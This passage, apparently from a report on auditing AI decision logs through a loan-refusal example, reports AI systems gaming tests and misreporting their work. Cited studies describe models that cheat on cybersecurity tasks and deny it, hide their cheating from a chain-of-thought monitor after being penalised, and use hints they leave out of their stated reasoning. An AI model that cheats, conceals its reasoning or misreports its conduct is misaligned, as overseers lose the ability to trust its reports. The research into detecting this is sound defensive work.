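Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to get one invented passage past the checks in each of 100 records. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from the same record, and all passed because the check tested only whether the sentence had ever occurred. A stricter version of the check stopped every attempt in the second round of 50, but it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

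In a harder experiment, the harness reported failed tests as passed, both to the model and in the record. The record of messages couldn't reveal this because it contained the same false reports. The other half of the ledger exposed all 11 of them because it had logged the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure.

The method's check for inventions doesn't read the prompts that a harness writes. A run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the ledger has at most an exit code to compare it with. The evidence is also limited to five programming harnesses and fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes each, which are quite different from a lender's loan decisions.

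The most important assumption in the loan case is that the ledger's operator is honest. If the lender ran both the harness and the ledger, it could falsify both. To address this, the researchers obtained the model provider's stored copies of the calls. All 708 copies from the runs with rules fixed beforehand matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls, so an examiner cannot count on finding a copy of every call.

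### Reconciling the two records

An examiner of the lender's log could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim, the period, the records needed, who writes each of them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao asks auditors to settle all this before they read any records.
2. Find outside records that the relevant events cannot avoid. For the loan these might be the model provider's copies of requests and replies, the credit bureau's list of enquiries, and the mailing service's list of letters.
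3. Match events by an identifier that software assigns, such as a request number. Two refusals with the same wording are easy to confuse.
4. Go from the outside record to the log. An event with no entry is a possible omission.
5. Go from the log to the outside record. An entry with no event is a possible invention, and an entry with different content is a possible error or rewrite.
6. Dismiss a difference only if a rule fixed in advance explains it.
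7. Report the claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable. If it is undecidable, name the missing record.

The table applies steps 4 and 5 to the variation with the discarded approval, with two more invented discrepancies.

| Outside record | Lender's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Provider: first reply approves the loan | No entry | Possible omission |
| Provider: second reply refuses it, citing 46% | Same reply | Match |
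| Credit bureau: one enquiry | Two enquiries | Possible invention |
| Credit bureau: debts of $1,800 a month | $2,300 a month | Possible misreading or rewrite |

The findings are labeled "possible" because a mismatch can have an innocent cause. For example, a person may have sent the fourth email. The examiner still has to ask the lender what happened.

Sometimes no outside record covers every event. Theodoro shows that an examiner may still be able to use capture-recapture, which is also used to estimate animal populations, to estimate how many events all the records missed. Suppose 100 decisions appear in both the lender's log and the mailing service's list, 30 appear only in the log and 20 only in the list. If each record misses decisions independently of the other, the estimated number missing from both is 30 × 20 / 100 = 6.

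Theodoro tested a version of this on a system whose logging components he repeatedly shut down and restarted. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. He excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting those as failures would make the result 269 of 300.

The estimate depended on comparing activity logs with a different kind of record, the final state of the system after the agents had finished. With two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had affected both logs. The method can also fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that were not visible in the final state, and the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. A lender that kept its most awkward decisions out of both records would make the estimate fail in the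 same way.

### What a second writer can confirm about the reasons

Many of an agent's statements about its actions can be checked against records the agent didn't write. If it says it ran a test, the exit code can confirm or refute that, and if it says it requested a credit report, the bureau's list of requests can do the same. A statement about why a model reached a decision can't be checked this way, because no comparable event happens outside the model.

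The ledger can show only that the model produced the reasoning text. When Dai and colleagues scored their readers' citations, they accepted the agent's own words from the ledger as evidence that the agent had said them, but not that its account of the fault was correct.

In the loan case, the provider's copy could confirm that the model, not the harness, wrote the sentence about the 46% ratio. It could also show that the request included the clerk's note, even if the lender's log omitted it. But the harness and model would have exchanged the same messages whether the ratio or the note led to the refusal. By Zhao's reasoning about identical records, an examiner who has only the messages must call the faithfulness of the stated reason undecidable, no matter how many parties kept copies.

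## Reconstructing the decision from the record

An examiner who has checked the seal and looked for missing or false entries can try to reconstruct the decision. People use that word for three different tasks:

- Retracing means following the recorded steps in order and checking that each fits the ones before it. For the loan, the examiner reads the application, the credit bureau's reply and the lending policy, then recalculates $2,300 / $5,000 = 46%.
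- Rerunning means giving the same model the same input again and comparing the outputs.
- Proving means showing that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. An applicant might want this if the lender names one model in its records but may have used a cheaper one.

A full transcript is enough for an examiner to retrace a decision long after the model is gone, but not to rerun it. Brandes accepts that some decisions cannot be derived again, and asks that the record include the reason in those cases. This helps readers who would otherwise assume that a decision was computed when someone had exercised judgement.

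### What the record has to hold

| Item | Retracing | Rerunning | Proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context: instructions, application and clerk's note, in the order the model received them | Needed | Needed | Needed, or a hash of it |
| Retrieved documents and tool results, such as the bureau's reply | Needed | Needed, as they stood at the time | Part of the context |
| Text of the policy then in force | Needed | Needed if the model received it | Part of the context |
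| Exact model version | Helpful | Needed | Needed, usually as a hash of the model's weights |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Not needed | Needed for an identical output | Needed if the proof covers the random choices |
| Serving software and hardware | Not needed | Needed for an identical output | Depends on the method |

A rerun has to use the bureau's stored reply, because a fresh enquiry might return different debts if the applicant has since repaid a loan. It also has to use the policy that applied at the time of the decision, because the lender may have since raised its limit from 43% to 45%.

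The model name in a log may not identify the version that ran, because providers often offer an alias that points to whichever version is newest. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) gives a fictional example of a company whose contract summaries start to omit an exception to a liability clause. The company had tested a version from 2 March, but by the time of the error the alias pointed to one from 18 April, which shortened exceptions more aggressively. The company's log contained only the alias.

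Schmalbach proposes that providers issue a "route receipt" with each answer, a short record of how the service handled the request. It would show whether the model name was fixed or an alias, whether a backup model answered, which tools ran, and whether the service cut the input short. In the example, the receipt rules out a backup model and points to the change of version. Schmalbach surveyed the documentation of eight platforms and serving programs in April 2026. Several supplied parts of a receipt, but none issued a portable one with each answer.

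None of the proposed format's ten compulsory fields records the exact model version that answered, which is a weakness for anyone who wants to rerun a decision. A valid receipt could therefore record that the model name was an alias without giving the version behind it. Schmalbach also warns that even a detailed receipt cannot guarantee the same answer again, because search results, file indexes and the provider's systems change.

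### Retired models and hidden reasoning

OpenAI will shut down the GPT-5 version dated 7 August 2025 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months later. If a lender used it to refuse a loan in late 2025 and the applicant complains in 2027, the examiner will not be able to rerun the decision through the standard interface. Versions that customers fine-tuned on their own data will be shut down at the same time. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but notice for preview models can be as short as about two weeks. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity.

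Stored instructions can disappear too. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its reusable prompts, which let customers keep instructions on its servers, and told customers to move the text into their own software. If a decision record gives only the identifier of such a prompt, readers may no longer be able to retrieve the text after that date.

Newer models do not always have a dated version to record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that snapshots let customers lock in one version of a model, but it lists this model only under the undated name "gpt-6-astra". A lender can log that name, but could not tell from the name alone whether the model behind it had later changed.

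The chain of thought is harder still to preserve. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, and Anthropic's documentation describe similar arrangements:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Not available | Not available | Not available |
| Readable summary | On request | On request for newer models | On request |
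| Encrypted reasoning | On request | With every block of reasoning | With every reasoning step |

Hidden reasoning can make up most of a model's output. In a sample response from OpenAI, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning that the customer pays for but cannot see. Anthropic's documentation from October 2025 says that an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, returned its full reasoning, and that customers who need the same from Claude 4 models can contact the sales team. The current documentation lists no setting that returns the full reasoning.

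A lender can seal the encrypted copy of the reasoning, but an examiner can do little with it. Anthropic lets only certain models read each other's encrypted reasoning, and copies from Claude Fable 5.2 work only with that model and its twin, Mythos 5.2, in the account that produced them or a linked one. If an examiner sends the copy back and asks the model to write out the reasoning, the model may refuse. The interface also checks that the earlier conversation is unchanged, so it could reject the request if the examiner deleted the clerk's note and sent the rest back with the original reasoning attached.

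A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids most of these problems. It can store the weights with their hash, keep the raw chain of thought, and run the same version years later.

### Receipts that leave out the chain of thought

Schmalbach argues that a route receipt should never include the chain of thought, even when it influenced the answer. He sees the receipt as a record of a transaction, like a shop's receipt, and would leave explanations to other documents. The receipt may be passed along with the answer to users, customers and researchers, so anything in it will spread. He also thinks a demand to publish everything would fail because providers have legitimate reasons to protect safety systems and proprietary methods. They might, however, agree to disclose a short list of facts. Anthropic gives a similar reason for returning only summaries of the chain of thought,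 which is to prevent misuse.

This limits what an examiner can later reconstruct. Suppose the model in the loan case had written, before its answer, that the clerk advised refusal and that the ratio would serve as the reason. The receipt would record the model version, the tools used and the completion of the request, but would omit the one passage that mentioned the note. Schmalbach requires receipts to flag every redacted field and gives auditors the fullest view. But his format has no field for the chain of thought, so even an auditor would see no sign that a passage was missing.

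How much is lost this way depends on how useful the chain of thought is as evidence. Even an unfaithful one can provide a lead, because if it mentions the clerk's note, the examiner knows what to change in a rerun. There is therefore a much stronger case for leaving it out of a receipt that customers see than for destroying it. A provider could keep the text private and put only its hash in the receipt, so that a court could later demand the text and use the hash to check that it was the original.

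### Why the same input can give different outputs

Even if the lender has kept everything and the model is still available, a rerun may produce a different answer. One reason is that language models usually choose their words partly at random. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software draws one. If the model gave "refused" a probability of 70% and "approved" 30%, about three in ten reruns would approve the loan.

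Two settings can reduce this variation. A temperature of zero makes the software pick the most probable token every time. A seed fixes the starting point of the random number generator, so it repeats the same draws. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says that outputs from a seed are only "(mostly) deterministic", and asks customers to monitor a "system fingerprint" that changes when OpenAI alters its configuration. OpenAI warns of a small chance that responses will differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which sells access to the same kind of interface, adds that requests allowing longer answers are generally less repeatable.

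These controls are now disappearing. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and customers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. They must also remove the option that returned token probabilities, which would have shown an examiner how close the decision was. A customer reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the company's newer interface has no seed setting. Anthropic's current models reject any temperature other than the default, and its latest interface version rejects the setting altogether. Google still accepts a temperature setting, but *Gemini 3 デベロッパー ガイド*, a Japanese edition of its developer guide, strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 for Gemini 3 models.

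#### Rounding and batches

Even at temperature zero, the arithmetic can vary. Computers store the numbers in a model with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of an addition can affect the total. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding 4 again gives 1,000.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the bracket is 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

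A language model performs billions of such additions. To save time, a provider's servers process requests from many customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the chips divide up the sums. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore alter the last digits of the result. This usually makes no difference, but if "refused" and "approved" are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then generates every later token from a different starting point.

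In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect and removed it. The researchers sent one prompt 1,000 times to an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero and received 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. They then rewrote the main operations so that the sums for each request ran in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. This method is slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best repeatable version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary software. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes of this kind.

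This helps a lender that runs its own model, provided the lender also records the software version and chip type, because a change in either can alter the order of the sums. Customers of a hosted model can use such a mode only if the provider offers it.

#### Reading a set of reruns

When a decision can't be repeated exactly, an examiner can rerun it many times and report how often each outcome occurs. For example, if a model that refused a loan refuses it again in 98 of 100 reruns, the recorded refusal was typical. If it refuses in only 55, the model was almost as likely to approve the loan, and the record of a single run would not show this.

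The second result would also be evidence against the stated reason. The ratio is 46% and the limit 43% in every run, so a model that strictly applied the limit would refuse every time. Something else, even if only chance, must have affected which runs ended in refusal and which in approval. But 100 refusals would not confirm the stated reason, just as a single matching rerun does not.

### Attestation and proofs of inference

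A rerun cannot show which model produced the original output, since two models may well give the same answer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that organisations sometimes claim to run one program when people suspect them of running another. A "trusted computer", as the survey defines it, can certify that a given output came from running a given program on a given input. Special hardware and cryptographic proof are two ways to provide this certification.

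#### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. In outline, a certificate from such a chip, known as an attestation, works like this:

1. The manufacturer places a private key in the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. The chip loads the serving software and the model's weights into the protected area and hashes them.
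3. The program inside creates a second pair of keys, for signing its outputs.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the hash, the new public key and a random number supplied by the person checking. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
5. The checker verifies the manufacturer's endorsement and compares the hash with that of the expected model.
6. For each request, the program signs the input and output together.

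The checker has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to attack, and has to get the right model's hash from a reliable source. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model requests on Nvidia's H100 chips, and almost none for larger models and longer inputs.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

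A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. It convinces the checker that a computation was correct without revealing the secrets used in it, here the provider's weights:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights.
2. It translates the model's operations into equations over whole numbers, which means rounding the weights.
3. It runs the model on the input and keeps every intermediate value.
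4. From these values it computes a short proof that all the equations hold and that the weights match the commitment.
5. The checker tests the proof against the commitment, the input and the output.

Allen and colleagues note that checking a proof typically takes far less computation than repeating the original computation. Most of the work is in producing the proof. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes to produce and was less than 200 kilobytes. The time may have fallen since, but large open-weight models now have hundreds of billions of parameters. At similar speeds, a lender could produce a proof for a disputed refusal but hardly for every application. This may be enough for disputes, because a provider that keeps the weights and the input can compute a proof months later, whereas an attestation has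 to be made at the time of the decision.

#### What a certificate would settle about the loan

Either method would let the examiner write that the model with this fingerprint received this file, including the clerk's note, and produced the refusal and the sentence about the ratio. That would remove the suspicion about a cheaper model.

A certificate would not rule out the variation in which the harness discarded an approval and asked again. Both replies were genuine outputs, so both could have valid certificates, and the lender could show only the refusal. A certificate also does not show that the input is true. Allen and colleagues explain that a trusted computer can confirm which website a figure came from but not that the website is right, and the same applies to a debt figure from a credit bureau.

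The certificate also doesn't show which input determined the outcome. The model processed the ratio and the clerk's note in the same run, and the proof confirms every multiplication on both.

### Two routes to the same answer

Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, built an example small enough to show exactly what an input and an output leave open. The model receives four numbers from 0 to 15, called a, b, c and d, and computes two intermediate states and an answer. "Mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16:

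- first state = (a + b + c) mod 16
- second state = (5 × first state + d) mod 16
- answer = second state mod 8

The network is built so that nothing can bypass these states. The part that computes the second state receives only the first state and d, and the part that gives the answer receives only the second state. Belay runs each input twice, once normally and once after adding 8 to the first state. For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), the two runs are:

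| | Normal run | Altered run |
|---|---|---|
| First state | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Second state | 5 × 4 + 1 = 21, remainder 5 | 5 × 12 + 1 = 61, remainder 13 |
| Answer | 5 | 13 mod 8 = 5 |

This happens for every input. Adding 8 to the first state adds 40 to the next calculation, which is 8 more than a multiple of 16, so the second state also shifts by 8. The last step divides by 8 and keeps the remainder, so the shift disappears.

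A log with the input (1, 1, 2, 1) and the answer 5 fits both runs. Rerunning the model doesn't show which run happened, because it would go through 4 and 5 and return the recorded answer even if the original run had gone through 12 and 13. The loan refusal has the same structure if we imagine the ratio as one route and the clerk's note as the other.

#### Carrying evidence of the route

Belay aimed to make the output contain evidence of how it was produced. Monitoring code inside the system recorded each state as the model used it and protected the record with a secret key. The confirmed first state then influenced the wording of a short report. Each report had 24 places where the software could choose among eight interchangeable words, such as "here" or "now". Each of the 16 possible states made a different half of the words slightly more likely. A detector that knew the 16 patterns compared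 them with the words in eight reports from each run.

Both runs used the same random draws, so only the state could change the wording. The printed numbers were also the same, so a reader who relied on the printed value of the first state would have been misled about at least one run, and only the wording revealed the difference.

Belay tested a simple network with 12,648 parameters and a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 546,088 parameters. For each, the method succeeded on all 128 matched pairs in a public test and on all 128 other pairs that Belay had set aside before training. A pair counted as a success only if both runs followed the expected route, the protected records passed verification, and the detector identified the right state each time.

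The result depends on Belay's assumption that nobody has compromised the monitoring code, the verifier or the secret keys. If the lender controlled all three, it could record a state of 4 for a run that used 12, much as it could re-sign a rewritten log. Belay also concedes that a separate protected record, where one can be stored, is simpler and stronger than a pattern in the wording. Decision records are usually stored, so the pattern would matter mainly for text that was separated from its log.

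#### A state that nobody labelled

In these experiments, Belay chose the intermediate states in advance and trained the models to produce them. To test whether a similar state would appear without that training, Belay trained three more transformers on the answers alone, and all three learned the task perfectly. Belay then applied linear probes, simple statistical models that estimate a value from a network's internal numbers, at 20 places in one of the three.

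No probe met the standard set beforehand. The best identified the first state 23.8% of the time, against about 6% for guessing among 16 equally common values. For the remainder after division by 8, which is all the answer requires, the best probe was right 45.5% of the time, against about 12.5% for guessing. The probes evidently picked up some information about the state, but not enough to record their output as the state the model used. Belay stopped there and did not examine the other two models. The information may still be present, but spread across several places or stored in a form that linear probes cannot read.

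A lender's language model is closer to these last transformers than to the engineered ones. Nobody trained it to pass through a labelled state for "ratio above limit" or "clerk advised refusal". Monitoring code could record which of these reasons the model used only if researchers first found such a state inside it, or a designer built a system that forced the decision through one.

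## Why the recorded reasoning can differ from the real process

If the clerk's note caused the loan model's decision, the sentence about the debt-to-income ratio could still have ended up in the record for several reasons. These can lie in how language models work or in the lender's own software, and more than one can affect the same record.

### The reason comes after the decision

Suppose the lender's harness requires a reply with two fields, "outcome" and then "reason". The model has already written "refused" when it starts on the reason, so a likely continuation is a sentence that would justify a refusal. Here it can write that 46% is more than 43%, which is in the file. It could write the same sentence even if the note determined the outcome.

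The sealed entry may not show whether the model wrote the outcome or the reason first, because the canonical form in RFC 8785 always puts "outcome" before "reason". An examiner needs the prompt or the model's raw reply to find the original order.

A model may settle on an answer before it writes anything, so a reason that comes first in the record may not have guided the decision. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, showed that reasoning text can change to fit an answer that came from elsewhere. They gave five small models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. While a model wrote its reasoning, they altered its internal numbers to push it towards the wrong answer. In one case, the unaltered model stated a true premise and answered correctly, but the altered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball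 player and gave the answer that this supported. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

A careful reader could catch either error, but the loan model's reasoning could support refusal without making one, because the file already contains a true premise for it. The experiment is also artificial, since the researchers forced the answer, and when they tried the same thing on a reasoning model, it rarely changed the outcome.

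### The model need not write down what it used

For every token it produces, a language model runs the text so far through a stack of layers. The layers can draw on any earlier part of the text, including the prompt, so the clerk's note can affect the word "refused" without appearing in the chain of thought. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as two routes, one from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, and a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. It measures the shortcut with a quantity called conditional mutual information:

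I(prompt; answer | chain of thought)

This quantity measures how much the prompt still reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the chain of thought. If it is near zero, the chain of thought contains everything in the prompt that was relevant to the answer. Suppose an examiner collects many runs with identical reasoning about the ratio, and the model refuses in 95% of those with the note in the file but only 60% of those without it. The quantity is then above zero, and the note must have affected the answer by a route that bypasses the chain of thought. A value of zero is not enough for faithfulness, because the chain of thought might contain all the relevant information and still not influence the answer. The framework therefore requires that influence separately.

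The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much models can do without written working in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models solved would take the student about 6 minutes. Both figures estimate the difficulty of the problems, not the time the models took.

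A separate estimate in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is similar but rougher. It suggests that without a chain of thought, GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate depends on a guess. Many of the tests were too easy for the model, so the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer problems and assumed that it would fail them all. Without that assumption, the figure was two and a half hours. The model's ability was also very uneven. It was perfect on questions that required up to ten lookups in a row, but solved only 15% of a set of KenKen number puzzles.

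The same post reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on competition maths questions rose by about 12 percentage points when researchers appended a meaningless count from 1 to 500 to the questions. Extra tokens give a model room for more computation even if they contain no information about the problem. The length of a recorded chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that its content produced the answer.

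Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text, and that some changes of architecture also improve this ability. Developers try to improve text prediction anyway.

To decide this loan, a model only has to divide $2,300 by $5,000, compare the result with 43%, and read the note. A current model can do this without writing out any steps, so it doesn't have to mention what it used. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) surveys experiments that plant a hint in the question. These experiments have repeatedly found models using the hint and leaving it out of their reasoning.

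### Training rewards something other than accurate reasons

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, trace many faults of language models to the way training scores each output separately. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output y for an input x, and training adjusts it to raise the average of:

reward(x, y)

For the loan, x is the file and y is the refusal with its reason. The reward for "46% exceeds the 43% limit" is the same whether the ratio or the note produced the refusal, because neither x nor y contains that information. Training could pick up the difference only by comparing replies to related files. Pres and colleagues propose a consistency function for this:

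φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

If x₁ is the file with the note and x₂ is the same file without it, φ could give a low score when the outcomes differ but the stated reason mentions only the ratio. They treat accurate self-description as a relational goal of this kind. Ordinary training doesn't aim for it, though it might produce it as a by-product.

Ordinary training can also make the problem worse. Pres and colleagues note that training on people's preferences can teach models to shift their answers towards a user's stated beliefs. A clerk's note advising refusal is a stated belief, so a model that has learned this may follow the note but cite the policy in its stated reason, which is also shaped by what readers like.

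Some developers have tried scoring the reasoning text directly. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by making the program exit before the tests ran. The model often wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat, and a second model reading the text could flag this. The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the second model flagged the reasoning. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing that it planned to cheat but kept cheating in a large share of runs.

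A lender could produce the same effect with good intentions if it penalised the loan model in training each time the model's reasons mentioned a clerk's advice. The model could avoid the penalty by ignoring the advice or by using it without mentioning it, and the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two.

Pressure on the length of the text seems less harmful than pressure on its content. Developers apply it because long reasoning is slow and expensive, but shorter text could omit important parts. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways of applying this pressure to three reasoning models and finds that it isn't always harmful. It also cites an earlier experiment in which a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on how useful the reasoning was for monitoring. However, some models in that experiment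 learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words.

Training can also improve disclosure, which is the aim of Hase and Potts's method. A decision record doesn't show any of this, so an examiner who wants to know whether training scored the wording of the reasons has to ask the model's developer.

### A summary leaves out the decisive passage

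A provider's summary can omit a short but decisive passage. In an invented case, the loan model writes 600 words about income, debts and the policy, then one line: "The clerk says refuse, so refuse, and give the ratio as the reason." A summariser that keeps the main topics could reduce this to "The model compared the applicant's debts with the policy limit and refused the application." That summary is accurate, but it leaves out the only evidence of the note's role, so the ratio appears to be the real reason for the refusal when it was a pretext.

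Summaries do sometimes leave out important reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that summaries from Claude models were about a fifth as long as the full reasoning, and one summary of a maths solution covered only the formatting of the answer. The invented example of the clerk is still partly hypothetical, because its omission is harder to notice. A reader can easily see that a summary of a maths solution lacks the mathematics, but a summary missing one line about a clerk looks complete.

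### An explanation method misdescribes the scoring model

If the lender used a conventional scoring model and SHAP computed the reasons, the scores can hide a difference that matters to the applicant. Take two invented models that respond to a high ratio and a hostile note:

| Ratio above 43% | Note advises refusal | Model A: either is enough | Model B: both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Approved | Approved |
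| Yes | No | Refused | Approved |
| No | Yes | Refused | Approved |
| Yes | Yes | Refused | Refused |

Suppose SHAP's background profile is an applicant with a low ratio and no note. The feature SHAP switches on first gets all the credit for the refusal in model A, while the second gets it in model B. SHAP averages over the two possible orders, so both models' records show 0.5 for the ratio and 0.5 for the note. The records would be identical, but without the note, model A would still refuse this applicant and model B would approve the loan.

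The method can also be wrong because it tests the model on unrealistic inputs. If SHAP replaces the 46% ratio with a typical 30% but leaves the income and debt payments alone, the three figures contradict each other. The model may treat such an application very differently from a real one. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this by building classifiers that relied on a sensitive attribute, such as gender in a set of German credit data, for realistic inputs and on harmless features for artificial ones. LIME attributed the classifiers' decisions to the harmless features. SHAP was harder to mislead, but it sometimes made the same mistake.

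That experiment required intent. A more ordinary and probably more common failure is a list of features that leaves out the cause. If the method scores 21 fields from the application form and the note isn't among them, the reason codes will attribute the decision to those 21 fields, even if the note caused it.

### The model misreports its own conduct

In another version of the loan record, the reason field ends with "the clerk's note played no part in this decision". If the note did affect the decision, the model's account of its decision is inaccurate.

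UK AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because the monitor used to detect cheating may have missed some.

A false denial can come from ignorance of the real process. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate total while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had no evident reason to mislead anyone about addition, and most likely reproduced the explanation people usually give.

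Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the cheating. An agent's actions are normally part of the text it is working from, whereas its internal arithmetic is not. Even so, a model might have the facts in front of it and not classify them as cheating. Several kinds of evidence would help to separate a knowing misreport from an unknowing one:

- **A correct account elsewhere.** If the raw chain of thought gives the note as the reason and the reason field denies it, the accurate information was available when the model wrote the denial.
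- **Sensitivity to consequences.** An examiner can ask about the note under two sets of instructions, one that permits clerks' advice and one that forbids it. Suppose the note changes decisions equally often under both, but the model admits its influence only where the advice is allowed. That points towards concealment.
- **Admissions that track the facts.** A model might simply agree with whatever the instructions suggest. The examiner should therefore include files where removing the note makes no difference, and see whether the admissions stop.
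- **No advantage over an outsider.** If the model predicts the effect of notes on its own decisions no better than a different model does, it probably has no special access to the cause.

"Knowing" here means only that the model's output contradicted accurate information that was available to it. That is enough reason for the examiner to stop relying on the model's other denials.

### People misreport their reasons too

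The last of those tests has a precedent in psychology. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own judgements. In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and chose the best. The shares choosing each pair, from left to right, were 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had any effect.

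Another experiment they describe is closer to the loan. Students judged a job applicant from a file in which the researchers varied details, such as whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. The students' reports of which details had swayed them mostly failed to match the measured effects, but did match the guesses of people who had only heard what the details were. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves largely from shared theories about what normally influences such a judgement, so their reports are right when the theory happens to be right.

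Critics have challenged both the inference and the experiments. Smith and Miller (1978) pointed out that researchers detect an effect like this by comparing groups, while each participant sees only one version and has nothing to compare it with. They also objected that the theory was hard to refute, since Nisbett and Wilson could explain any accurate report by saying the participant's own theory happened to be right. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that accuracy depends greatly on when and how the researcher asks. People can report fairly well what they are attending to while they work on a problem, but a researcher who later asks them why is often asking about something they never attended to. Newell and Shanks (2014) questioned the stockings result. If shoppers looked from left to right and tended to prefer the pair they had seen most recently, position affected their choice by changing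 how good each pair seemed, and "it seemed the best quality" was a true report of the immediate cause.

The objections limit the conclusion to some causes and some kinds of question, but the job-applicant result largely holds, because the students' reports in that study were no more accurate than outsiders' guesses. The clerk in the loan example might also be wrong about why he advised refusal. Ericsson and Simon's distinction partly applies to records, since a chain of thought resembles thinking aloud and a reason field filled in afterwards resembles an answer to a later "why". But Ericsson and Simon had grounds for believing that what people say during a task draws on what they are attending to, and a similar claim about a model's text would require separate evidence.

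### When the written steps have to do the work

One reason to trust some recorded reasoning is that a model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps for each token. To go further, it must write an intermediate result into the text and read it back. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish this use of text for computation from its use for rationalisation. They repeated earlier experiments in which models had relied on a hint without mentioning it, but changed the hint so that using it took several steps. The models then wrote those steps in their chain of thought.

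Other experiments fit the argument. On most of their tasks, Cox and colleagues could predict a model's answer before it began reasoning. Their predictions were much less accurate on a logic task, which was also the task where written steps most improved the model's accuracy. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of individual steps. They cut off a small model's maths solution after each step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one solution, a line in which the model questioned the coordinates of a point raised that share from about 52% to about 94%. A similarly worded earlier line made no difference. Solutions to hard competition problems nearly always contained at least one step that mattered, while those to easier problems often had none.

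The model may still have needed its written reasoning to reach a solution that had no decisive step. It wrote new reasoning in each of the 50 continuations, so the result shows only that no particular step was critical. The steps that matter are also hard to identify by reading. When Du and colleagues asked language models to find them from the text, even the better models fell well short of the best performance the data allowed.

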